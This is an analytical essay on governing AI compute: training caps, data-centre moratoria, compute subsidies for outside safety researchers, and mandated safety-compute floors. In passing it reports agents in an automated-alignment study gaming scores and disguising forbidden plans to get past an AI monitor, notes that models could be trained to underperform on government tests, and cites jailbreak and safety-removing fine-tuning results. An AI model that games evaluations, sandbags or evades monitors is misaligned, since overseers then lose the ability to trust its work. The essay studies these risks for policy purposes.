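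The objection that caps destroy value is strongest against limits on total supply, which affect every user and may not reduce frontier training. It is weaker against a short ban on large training runs. Fist and colleagues themselves see "huge value" in spreading existing AI abilities, which a training ban would not prevent. But Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, and the loss would grow each year as people missed out on further improvements.

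### Who sets the limit

A cap needs an authority to set the limit, grant exceptions and inspect data centres. Sastry and colleagues warned that a government could use such powers against critics or to protect favoured companies. Under the Sanders bill, for example, one official could change the threshold over time, and could help a company by setting it just above that company's planned model and just below its rival's.

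Honest officials could also set a limit badly. No government has capped training runs, so there is no direct record of either problem. The nearest comparison is moratoria on data centres, which already restrict the supply of compute in parts of the United States.

In Texas, for example, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit on 3 August 2026 of all data centres seeking to connect to the state's power grid, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*. The grid operator, ERCOT, responded the same day by pausing its first joint study of large power users and ceasing to approve connections for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. On 21 September Abbott also halted environmental permits. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) gives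 his reasons as the reliability and security of the grid, household electricity bills and local water supplies, rather than AI safety.

The pause applied to any data centre that drew enough power, whether it was a frontier training cluster, a hospital's cloud provider or a cryptocurrency mine. The conditions for lifting it were also loose. Abbott had said the permit halt would last until ERCOT completed its audit, but the state resumed issuing permits on 16 November, while the audit was reportedly still under way. The pause on grid connections apparently remained in force on 28 November.

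Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that an early permit went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project. Companies have reason to court officials who can stop and restart a whole industry's permits, though this permit is not evidence of favouritism. The next governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium as soon as she takes office in January.

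Other places have acted for similar reasons. New York imposed a one-year moratorium in July, and AI advocates feared it would embolden other states, according to *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026). On 3 November voters backed new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The most common type capped a site's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts. That would run roughly 18,000 H100 chips, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment. A cap that voters adopted with the local grid in mind can therefore be about as strict as some of the cluster bans that AI safety campaigners have proposed, but it doesn't stop a developer from building in the next county.

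So far these measures have barely slowed construction. In October, SemiAnalysis estimated that local moratoria would delay about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in the areas they cover (cited in Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). The estimate leaves out the Texas permit halt. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) found that construction starts fell by 28 per cent in the third quarter, but that October was the second-busiest month on record. The effect could become much larger, since governors or governors-elect have promised or imposed a pause in nine states, which together have 41 per cent of planned US capacity.

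The moratoria are good evidence that governments will restrict compute bluntly when voters are angry about something else. Nobody designed them to reduce the risks of AI, so they provide little evidence about how a specialised AI regulator would behave. They do suggest that a limit on supply would benefit existing data centres, which face less new competition under a moratorium and may be able to charge higher rents.

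### Slowing automated research only if necessary

Fist and colleagues look for a position between a cap and no restraint. They were responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research, meaning the use of AI systems to develop better AI. The signatories think companies are close to fully automating this work and that doing so would be dangerous.

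There is stronger evidence that AI research is becoming more automated than that automation has sped up progress. In one experiment at Anthropic, its models improved results on an open problem in AI safety by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. But independent tracking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in general capabilities as of August 2026. Fist and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare to slow automated research, but that its present state does not justify doing so.

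Under their plan, experts would first define which automated research activities posed severe risks and set thresholds for them. If an activity crossed a threshold, the government would consider giving companies incentives to move chips and staff away from it. Those resources could go into running existing models for customers, building new applications, safety research, or defences against AI-assisted attacks. Because the chips would stay in use, the plan addresses much of the complaint about lost value. Its thresholds also avoid the weakness of counting FLOP because they are based on what AI systems can do.

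Setting the thresholds is the hard part. The report's illustrative examples include an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, and AI being used to design and make an effective biological weapon below a certain cost. Supporters of a cap would object to these thresholds because the dangerous system would already exist by the time either event happened. A threshold based on how quickly models were improving, which the report also mentions, would give earlier warning.

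Moving chips from research to inference may also restrain AI development less than it appears to. Automated researchers are running models, so a company could report more inference while its AI systems kept designing their successors. Power meters can help distinguish training from inference, but they cannot show whether a model is answering customers or doing AI research. Inspectors would need a way to check what the model is doing without exposing commercial secrets. Fist and colleagues say that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on this kind of verification, and that without better technology pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing".

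The report rules out any new regulatory system that officials or companies would be likely to misuse. Its proposal still relies on political leaders to coordinate the shift of resources, so it reduces the danger of arbitrary power without removing it.

The Trump administration has refused to slow AI development, which makes a federal cap unlikely while it is in office. Fist and colleagues make 23 recommendations, many of which do not require the administration to change its position. They want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, and they want government and industry to develop verification technology together. They also recommend stronger defences against cyber and biological attacks, which would be worth having even if automated research proved harmless.

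## The case for giving outside safety researchers compute

A subsidy for safety research avoids the main objections to a cap. It doesn't block useful models or require officials to decide how much compute is too much. Supporters of a cap also have reason to want the subsidy, because the halt they propose would end only once safety research had succeeded.

Funders would give computing power to safety researchers outside the AI companies, mostly in universities and non-profits, which is a narrower proposal than funding safety research in general. Proponents argue that these researchers do work that companies won't do, and that some of it costs more than the researchers can afford.

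### What outsiders can do that companies won't

A company that tests its own model has a commercial reason to find it safe. Outside researchers lack that incentive, and they have found serious weaknesses. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that lends chips to researchers, gives several examples on its *Compute Cluster* page. One team found a way to automatically bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models and obtain instructions for building a bomb. Another spent a few hundred dollars on further training for Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, which then refused fewer than 1 per cent of harmful instructions.

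A group of AI governance experts argued in *Future of compute review*, their evidence to a British government review, that whoever has large-scale compute shapes the direction of AI development. They also argued that giving academics more compute would improve scrutiny of commercial research.

Outsiders can also pursue ideas that companies have little incentive to fund, such as research that might show a company's main product can't be made safe. OpenAI made a version of this argument in February 2026. According to Business Today, it said that outside researchers are free to work on questions that don't fit a single company's plans, including ones that would matter if today's dominant methods stopped working.

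Neither argument shows that outsiders need more chips. The Llama 2 experiment was cheap, and a mathematician working on the theory of AI safety may need hardly any. The need is clearest when researchers have to train models themselves. To find out whether one change in pre-training makes a model safer, they have to train two models that differ only in that respect. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) estimates how long pre-training takes on university hardware. A model with 6.9 billion parameters would take 77 days on eight A100s, the Nvidia chips that preceded the H100. Comparing two such models would therefore occupy the machine for about five months, and both would be far smaller than frontier models.

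### What the programmes offer

As of September 2025, the CAIS cluster had a team to help its users and 256 A100s, equal to about 80 H100s by maximum speed. Running a single job at 40 per cent of its maximum speed, the whole cluster would take a year to reach 10^24 FLOP, but no user gets all of it. CAIS's *New Project Approval Form* limits jobs to 48 hours unless staff agree to a longer run, and the scheduling software gives lower priority to jobs that need many chips. The cluster therefore suits many small experiments better than a few large ones.

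CAIS lists dozens of papers that the cluster supported, on subjects from lie detection to malware. It is hard to say how many of them the researchers could have written without the cluster. By September 2025, CAIS was accepting new outside applications only from people who already had an AI safety research grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder.

The Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as their developers intend, gives mainly money. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched it in 2025. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can also receive cloud credits and API credits, which pay for use of a company's model over the internet. At the launch, the UK government offered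 up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon. Applications have since closed, and AISI said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, roughly a fifth of the total. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic among the other backers. Several companies are helping to fund researchers who may criticise their products. OpenAI says its money doesn't influence which projects AISI selects. That is a useful safeguard, but researchers who hope for another grant may still hesitate to embarrass a donor.

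OpenAI also runs a fellowship for outsiders, from September 2026 to February 2027. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* reports that fellows receive a monthly stipend, compute support, API credits and mentoring from OpenAI staff, but not access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce a paper, dataset or similar result.

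Nvidia made a much larger pledge on 14 October 2026, promising British researchers $250 million of compute over five years, or $50 million a year, for the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Most of it will go to the wider British safety and security research community. The rest will support Imperial College London and two research labs: BOLD, led by the University of Oxford, and SOFAIR, led by University College London. Nvidia will pay British cloud companies to provide the chips.

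The number of chips depends on the rental price. A year has 8,760 hours, so at a price of $2.95 an hour:

$50 million ÷ ($2.95 × 8,760) ≈ 1,930 chips running all year

That price comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which also covers the newer and faster B200. The table also includes the mid-October price of completed H100 rentals and the list prices of the cloud company Nebius, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

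| Chip and source of price | Price per hour | Chips that $50 million rents for a year |
|---|---|---|
| H100, completed rentals in mid-October | $2.74 | 2,080 |
| H100, late November | $2.95 | 1,930 |
| H100, Nebius list price from October | $4.50 | 1,270 |
| B200, Nebius list price from October | $8.50 | 670 |
| B200, late November | $9.52 | 600 |

At the late-November price, the H100s could perform about 2.4×10^25 FLOP in a year at the working rate used earlier, enough for one training run of roughly GPT-4's scale. If fifty teams shared them equally, each would have nearly 40 H100s all year, far more than most academics have now. This would cost Nvidia little, since its data-centre business takes in about $50 million an hour at its latest quarterly rate.

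Researchers can't yet plan around these numbers. Nvidia still has to agree on the providers, the technical design and the commercial terms. If it values the donation at list prices, researchers will get fewer chips than the market price suggests. If rents keep rising, the number of chips they get in later years is even less certain. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported in September that H100 rents had risen by 35 per cent since January and B200 rents by 120 per cent.

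The pledge also supports work that is not strictly safety research, such as SOFAIR's exploration of new designs for open-source AI. It is still a more targeted subsidy than general academic schemes such as the US National AI Research Resource, whose pilot provided compute to AI researchers of all kinds. CSET estimates that the pilot began with the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s.

### Whether compute is what researchers lack

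The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University asked American AI researchers this question in 2022. *The Main Resource is the Human* (CSET, 2023) reports the results, and its title is the main finding. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey in more detail.

The survey team collected contact details for about 27,000 people who had published papers in leading AI journals and conferences and about 3,900 people in industry. Fewer than 2 per cent of them responded, with 410 completing the survey and 123 completing part of it. Two-thirds of those who completed it worked in academia.

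Gelles and colleagues asked respondents what had mattered to their most significant recent project. Ninety per cent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important, while 52 per cent said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute.

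This is good evidence that compute was not the main shortage across AI research in 2022, but weaker evidence about safety research now. The survey predates ChatGPT and covered fields such as robotics and computer vision, where many projects need few chips. Musser, the 2023 report's lead author, wrote that policy should respond to the whole field, not just to "a few important but anomalous language models". That was reasonable advice for general science policy. But most of the research that CAIS highlights from its cluster concerns language models, so many safety researchers study the kind of model Musser called anomalous.

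The survey also contains signs that a lack of compute constrains research. Respondents who used the most compute worried most about getting enough of it, and more often named it as their first spending priority. Although 43 per cent of respondents had never rejected a project for lack of compute in the previous two years, 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised one. A revision may just mean using a smaller model, but that can matter a lot for safety research, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

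Khandelwal and colleagues found more dissatisfaction in April 2024, when they surveyed 50 academics, most of them doctoral students, at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use between one and eight chips for days at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for chips, and 41 per cent could not run one job across several machines.

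Khandelwal's group recruited respondents through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, and people who were short of chips may have been more eager to respond. The results are also compatible with CSET's, since someone can be unhappy with a cluster and still prefer to hire a colleague. The group's own experiments show how much skilled staff can do with existing chips. They found a combination of settings that would cut the time four A100s need to train a billion-parameter model from 41 days with ordinary settings to 18.

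A newer survey, Prolific's *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development*, asked directly about safety and alignment work, and 15 per cent of respondents named compute and resources as the biggest bottleneck. Human feedback came first with 30 per cent, followed by evaluation and gaps in theory. Prolific sells access to people who provide feedback on AI, so it benefits from that ranking. Practitioners at well-equipped companies may also worry less about compute than outside researchers do.

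In an online discussion, one alignment researcher proposed a shared cluster for academic groups and independent researchers, who were losing many hours to managing small servers and dealing with university bureaucracy. Another replied that Google already gave away large amounts of chip time for research, but that much of it went unused because researchers couldn't cover the other cloud charges. Those charges were less than $500 a month, even when paying them would unlock chip time worth more than $50,000 a month. This is one participant's claim, and the offer may have changed. But a survey about "compute" could easily miss the problem it describes, in which researchers are offered free chips and lack the small amount of cash needed to use them.

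Together, the surveys suggest that compute is a serious constraint for a minority of researchers who work with large models. This supports a targeted subsidy more than a large general one. CSET warned that providing large-scale compute could even increase inequality, presumably because the people best able to use it already have a lot.

### When compute buys labour

In the 2022 survey, hiring people and buying compute were separate choices. The distinction is now less clear, because a researcher can get some research labour by paying for inference to run AI agents.

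Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the most detailed test of this in safety research, which Anthropic published in August as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to users who try to get round the safeguards. For each fault, they set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's own models, to work on a small open-weight model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

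Four agents first reviewed the published research. Then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it and submitted the code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could read one another's findings before trying again.

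The score came from three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. For each one, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

fraction of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A method that raised a score from 0.4 to 0.7 would close half the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any fraction is zero, so they couldn't succeed by fixing the model on one benchmark and ignoring the others. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

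The agents improved the models on all ten faults. For each fault, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most gains held up when another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favoured the agents, because people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it, whereas the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores also somewhat overstates how well the agents' method works. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the result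 as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose what to measure and refine the most promising methods.

The costs explain why this matters for subsidies. An agent cost about $4 an hour in API fees, and the human researchers received $150 an hour. At those rates, a full run for one fault compares with one person's idea as follows:

- Five agents for 48 hours cost $960. Half an hour of H200 time for each of 150 methods adds about $520 at the late-November rental price of $6.88 an hour, for a total of roughly $1,500.
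- One person working for eight hours costs $1,200.

The agents cost about $300 more in total than the person, but they produced about 150 tested methods, compared with the person's one untested proposal. The agents' cost excludes the chips used for scoring and the human work of building the benchmarks, which could be substantial.

Many university groups already have enough chips for half-hour training runs on models this small. They may not have a thousand dollars for API fees, given how few have any cloud budget. The main experiment therefore supports giving researchers API credits at least as much as giving them a new cluster. Nvidia's donated chips couldn't run Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release its parameters. The chips could run open-weight models as agents, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether those would perform as well.

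Larger experiments would make chips more important. Chen and colleagues also ran 12 agents for a week on a 72-billion-parameter model, which is far larger than a typical academic can train. They expect some harder faults to appear only when a model works for days at a time, so researchers would need many long runs just to observe them.

More compute helps least where nobody can measure success. The agents worked on faults that already had good benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of alignment research is hard to supervise. Automated researchers could produce convincing work that contains a critical error neither people nor other agents notice, which would leave developers confident that a dangerous model was safe.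 A funder who paid for thousands of agents without also paying for people to check their work would make this more likely.

Even on the measurable tasks, Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most cases involved resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but some agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and reviewed the suspected cases, so the true rate could be higher if it missed some of its own cheating.

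### Money, staff or access to models

*Just Compute*, an online proposal, calls for a non-profit that would raise billions of dollars, buy advanced chips and share them among researchers working for the public good. A critic asked why anyone would prefer its credits to dollars. If compute is only one of several things researchers lack, cash seems more useful, since they can spend it on chips, salaries or anything else. Another commenter replied that chip time could become far more valuable once AI systems can automate research, so a non-profit that bought chips early would protect researchers from the price rise. The proposer said that giving compute was simpler to administer and easier to explain to donors, but accepted that running a data centre probably made no sense.

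Cash is usually better than compute credits when the funder can choose freely between them. Credits can also be an expensive way to help a group with steady needs. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to own, while reserving an equivalent one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. The lower figure may not include electricity and staff, but the gap is large. Some donors, however, can't give cash or wouldn't choose to. Nvidia offered compute, and nothing suggests that it would have given British universities $250 million in cash.

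Staff are harder to replace. CSET recommended pairing compute subsidies with measures to develop talent, and the improved training times in Khandelwal's experiments show how much one good engineer might help a small group. Agents may ease the staff shortage for routine experiments. In the Anthropic study, 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. People still had to decide which faults mattered and how to measure them, so a lack of experienced researchers would remain a problem even if agents ran most of the experiments.

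Outside researchers also need access to frontier models, which neither chips nor money can secure. With enough chips, they can retrain an open-weight model or examine its parameters. They can usually only send questions to a closed model through an API, which is enough to find ways round its safeguards but not to test how a change in training would have affected it.

In another part of the Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, close to the released model's 72 per cent. This was probably the study's most relevant experiment for current AI systems, but outside researchers could not have done it without Anthropic's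 cooperation, however much compute they had.

A subsidy could include that kind of access if companies agreed to provide it securely. So far the programmes offer much less. AISI's own staff have priority access to leading models, but the Alignment Project promises its outside researchers only cloud and API credits.

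## The case for making AI companies reserve compute for safety

An AI company's safety researchers can retrain its unreleased models, which outsiders can't, but they compete for chips with colleagues who build new products. A compute floor would legally require the company to reserve a share of its chips for safety research, leaving fewer for its other work.

A floor on the share of compute used for safety research subsidises that research and restricts a company's other uses of compute. Suppose a company uses 50 of every 100 units of compute for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. A floor of 25 per cent gives its safety researchers 20 more units, which come from capability research and customers. No chips have to sit idle, and taxpayers don't have to buy any. Because the floor is a percentage, the amount reserved for safety grows whenever the company adds chips.

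A company that moves a fifth of its chips into safety research may also fall behind rivals that don't. A law solves this problem, which no company can solve alone, by requiring the same share from all of them.

A floor of 25 per cent would be a large change. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research compute in one week of 2026. If research used three-quarters of the company's chips, safety work would have used less than 5 per cent of the total.

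### OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent

OpenAI tried a voluntary version in July 2023. It set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company dedicated 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to the problem, over four years.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. About six people who knew the team's work told Fortune that it never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). They said it got its chips through the ordinary quarterly budget, and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. Leike said when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The team did publish research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled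 a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later found that the team got around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer his questions. The pledge was also worded loosely enough for the company to dispute the charge. OpenAI had said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted other teams' alignment work towards the 20 per cent. One source told Kahn that nobody had defined how to calculate that figure. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. If OpenAI meant the last of these, it had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team, though that team was supposed to be the main user of the chips.

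Even if OpenAI had kept its pledge in full, the compute reserved for safety would soon have been a much smaller share of the company's total than the pledge suggested, because it covered only compute secured by July 2023. If the total had doubled every year, that fixed amount would have been 2.5 per cent of it three years later. A legal minimum would have to be based on a company's current compute and specify the period it covers and which uses count as safety.

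The team's supply of chips also depended on office politics. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to secure compute, and he stopped working at OpenAI after voting to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the sources said the shortage then got worse, though one said it had existed from the start. This is the best evidence for a legal minimum over a voluntary one, because a law would still apply after the researchers' allies had left.

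### The 70/25 proposal

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests more immediate ways to slow AI development within the United States. Like Fist and colleagues, the group was responding to the July letter from employees of AI companies. Its staff wrote the proposals in about a week and call them tentative.

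One proposal would require a frontier company to spend at least 70 per cent of its compute on serving outside customers. The company would also have to either spend at least 25 per cent on safety research and publish that research, or donate that compute to outside safety non-profits. This would leave at most 5 per cent for capability research, including training, experiments and AI systems that do research.

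At the company with shares of 50, 5 and 45 per cent, capability research would lose nine-tenths of its compute. Customers would gain 25 units and safety research 20. Safety research would then get five-sixths of all research compute. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers asked for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, and even that seemed ambitious.

With only a safety floor, the company could meet it by taking chips from its customers and continue capability research as before. The customer floor prevents this and protects the company's revenue, which should make the rule easier for the industry to accept. The AI Futures Project notes that a customer floor alone would slow development. If the government set the customer floor at 100 per cent, the rule would amount to a pause.

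Companies could try to get capability research done through their customers. For example, an outside firm might use a company's model to generate training data and sell it back to the company. The project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers do with their models. Auditors with the same access as trusted employees would check that customers were using the 70 per cent.

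The government could adjust the shares as it learned how well they worked. It would test each company's best models, including unreleased ones, and tighten the shares if the models were improving too fast. A company might train its models to do badly on those tests, but the project thinks auditors could usually catch this, for example by training the model further on the tested tasks and checking whether that revealed hidden ability.

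The project is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. Its staff's median estimates of when this will happen run from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start strict limits earlier, but all support a pilot now, preferably with a minimum of 5 to 20 per cent of compute reserved for safety.

The project forecasts the effects of starting the 70/25 rule at Automated Coder, assuming that the published safety work will speed up capabilities as much as giving capability research another 5 per cent of compute would. In this forecast, most of the extra time comes early, while models are still relatively weak. That is a drawback because the project thinks time is most valuable later, when the danger is greater and models are good enough to help with safety research.

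For that reason the project would ideally set a ceiling on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a limit such as 1 per cent a month. This would reward a company for making its systems safer as well as for slowing down. But it would also give the assessors wide discretion, and companies would press them to report low numbers. Fixed compute shares are cruder, but they apply equally to every company, so a government would find it harder to use them against one it disliked. It is also easier to prove that a company misused its chips than that a risk estimate was biased.

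### Publishing safety research instead of judging it

Any requirement to reserve a minimum amount of compute for safety gives companies a reason to relabel capability research as safety research. An auditor would struggle to stop them, because a company knows far more about its experiments than the auditor does, and because many experiments serve both purposes, such as those aimed at making a model follow instructions more reliably.

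The project's solution is to make companies publish everything they do with the reserved compute. A company that used it for capability research would pay for the chips and then give the results to its competitors. The auditor would mostly check that the company had published the work, and wouldn't have to decide what each experiment was for.

By default, companies would publish the code and results of every job. With prior approval, they could withhold some code, such as code that would reveal a model's design. Safety researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions, but the auditors would make sure any progress in capabilities was still published. The floor would start at about 5 per cent, which the project considers low enough to be harmless even if companies used all of it to advance capabilities. The government would adjust the rules until the compute produced safety research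 without much capability progress, and only then raise the floor to about 25 per cent.

Requiring companies to publish their safety research can make it less relevant. The most useful safety experiments often use a company's newest models and training code, which the company won't want to expose. It may run the experiments on an older or simpler system instead, and the results may not apply to the models that worry people most. Companies can still publish some work on newer models. When Anthropic tested automated safety researchers on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, it published the methods and scores without releasing the model. But if auditors allow companies to redact more, companies can hide more capability research among the safety work.

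Another drawback of publication is that foreign companies can read the papers too. The project would require companies to publish all AI research under an international agreement, but only safety research under a domestic rule, so that American companies don't give away their methods while foreign companies keep theirs secret. It adds that there is less reason for this limit if Chinese companies would steal the methods anyway.

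The rule also does little to make the safety research good. A company could meet its quota with easy experiments that reveal nothing embarrassing. Critics could see this, but the company would still have complied. If a published experiment improves capabilities, the whole industry gets the improvement, so the rule does more to discourage such research than to limit the harm from it. According to the project, one alternative is nearly as good. Auditors would check that the work was safety research, estimate how much it had improved the company's capabilities, and adjust the floor accordingly. This would protect secrets better, but it would require the judgements that publication was meant to avoid.

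The AI Futures Project says the US government could impose such rules almost immediately, but a commenter on its post pointed out that no existing statute mentions how companies allocate compute. He expected a new law and its detailed rules to take four to six years. Another commenter replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. A third noted that the only known case of auditors with employee-level access is the evaluation group METR's work at Anthropic, which is voluntary, so the company can end it when the findings become inconvenient. Bank examiners, by contrast, have access guaranteed by law. A compute floor would need a similar guarantee, which current policy is far from providing. Gan observes that the White House accord of September 2026, which six AI and chip companies signed, provides for outside audits but sets no compute aside for safety research.

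### Who should give up the compute

The 70/25 rule takes all the extra safety compute from capability research. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether it should come from the compute used to serve customers instead. He models one company from Automated Coder until its AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The company starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. If it keeps those shares, the period lasts 18 months.

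Gan's law of progress is:

pace = φ × (x × K)^ε

Here K is the company's total compute and x is the share in capability research, so x × K is the compute that capability research actually gets. The factor φ stands for how productive research is with the company's current model. It rises tenfold over the period, because better models do research faster. The exponent ε, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan assumes that ε is 1/2. If the company halves its research share, its pace is multiplied by:

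(1/2)^(1/2) ≈ 0.71

So a company with half the research compute still progresses at 71 per cent of the pace. The delay is also shorter than that figure suggests, because Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months. A slower company reaches the later stages when it has more chips. For a constant research share, his equations reduce to:

months = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 ÷ relative pace)

| Share in capability research | Pace relative to a 50 per cent share | Length of the period |
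|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 18 months |
| 25% | 71% | 22 months |
| 10% | 45% | 28 months |
| 5% | 32% | 33 months |

The bottom row shows the 70/25 rule. The row above it shows the same rule if published safety work adds as much to capabilities as another 5 per cent of compute would. On Gan's assumptions, the rule would delay the end of the period by 10 to 15 months. The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown in the United States alone can gain at most about a year, so the rule would use most of that time or slightly exceed it.

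In the model, safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of the company's normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for instance because the company learns from AI models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 per cent speeds up total safety learning by only about a fifth.

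If the reserved compute comes from serving customers, they get less service during the period, and capability research continues at full speed. If it comes from capability research, safety knowledge has more time to build up before each new level of capability, but the company also spends longer at each dangerous level. Customers lose in this case too, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need when the period ends.

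Whether the compute for extra safety research should come only from customers or also from capability research depends on how much those freed chips are worth to customers. If customers can use all of them, their share jumps from 45 to 95 per cent at the end of the period, so they lose a lot with every month of delay. The extra compute should then come from customers. If they can't use more than their original 45 per cent, they lose little from delay, and capability research should give up some compute as well. The break-even point is when customers can use a 63.5 per cent share.

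In his main result, Gan lets the regulator sacrifice 11.5 per cent of the value customers get during the period. If the company moves a constant share of compute from customers to safety, safety research rises to 14.8 per cent of compute and the probability of catastrophe, which he defines as a permanent loss of human control over AI, falls from 75 to 58 per cent. The same sacrifice lowers the probability further, to 51 per cent, if the company concentrates its safety research early. It then starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and returns to 5 per cent about halfway through the rise in capability. If the probability starts at 25 per cent instead of 75, this approach lowers it to 14 per cent.

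In the model, safety research works better when it is done early, because the knowledge it produces protects against everything that follows. Customers also lose less at that stage, since the AI systems are weaker and the company has fewer chips. At this budget, also cutting capability research would lower the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

### What the result depends on

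These probabilities come from a single-author preprint and depend on assumed inputs. The 75 per cent and the 18 months come from an example that the AI Futures Project made up to illustrate its risk ceiling. In the same example, good regulation lowers the risk to 40 per cent. Gan treats that as the effect of a 12-month pause and works backwards to find how productive safety research must be. He therefore assumes that safety research works well, so the fall from 75 to 51 per cent is not evidence that it does. When he cut the productivity of safety research to a quarter and left the underlying dangers unchanged, the probability at full speed was 98 per cent. Moving a constant share of compute from customers to safety lowered that only to 97 per cent.

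The choice between customers and capability research also depends on the assumptions. The table gives the values at which the choice no longer depends on how many freed chips customers can use.

| Assumption | Gan's starting value | Capability research should pay | Customers should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute in capability research | 50% | Above 64% | Below 42% |
| ε, the response of pace to compute | 0.5 | Below 0.31 | Above 0.85 |
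| Exponent for the value of compute to customers | 0.5 | At 0.25 | At 0.75 |
| Customer value the regulator may sacrifice | 11.5% | Above 30.2% | – |
| Safety learning that needs no dedicated compute | 50% | At 90% | – |
| Productivity of safety research | 100% | – | Below 13.6% |

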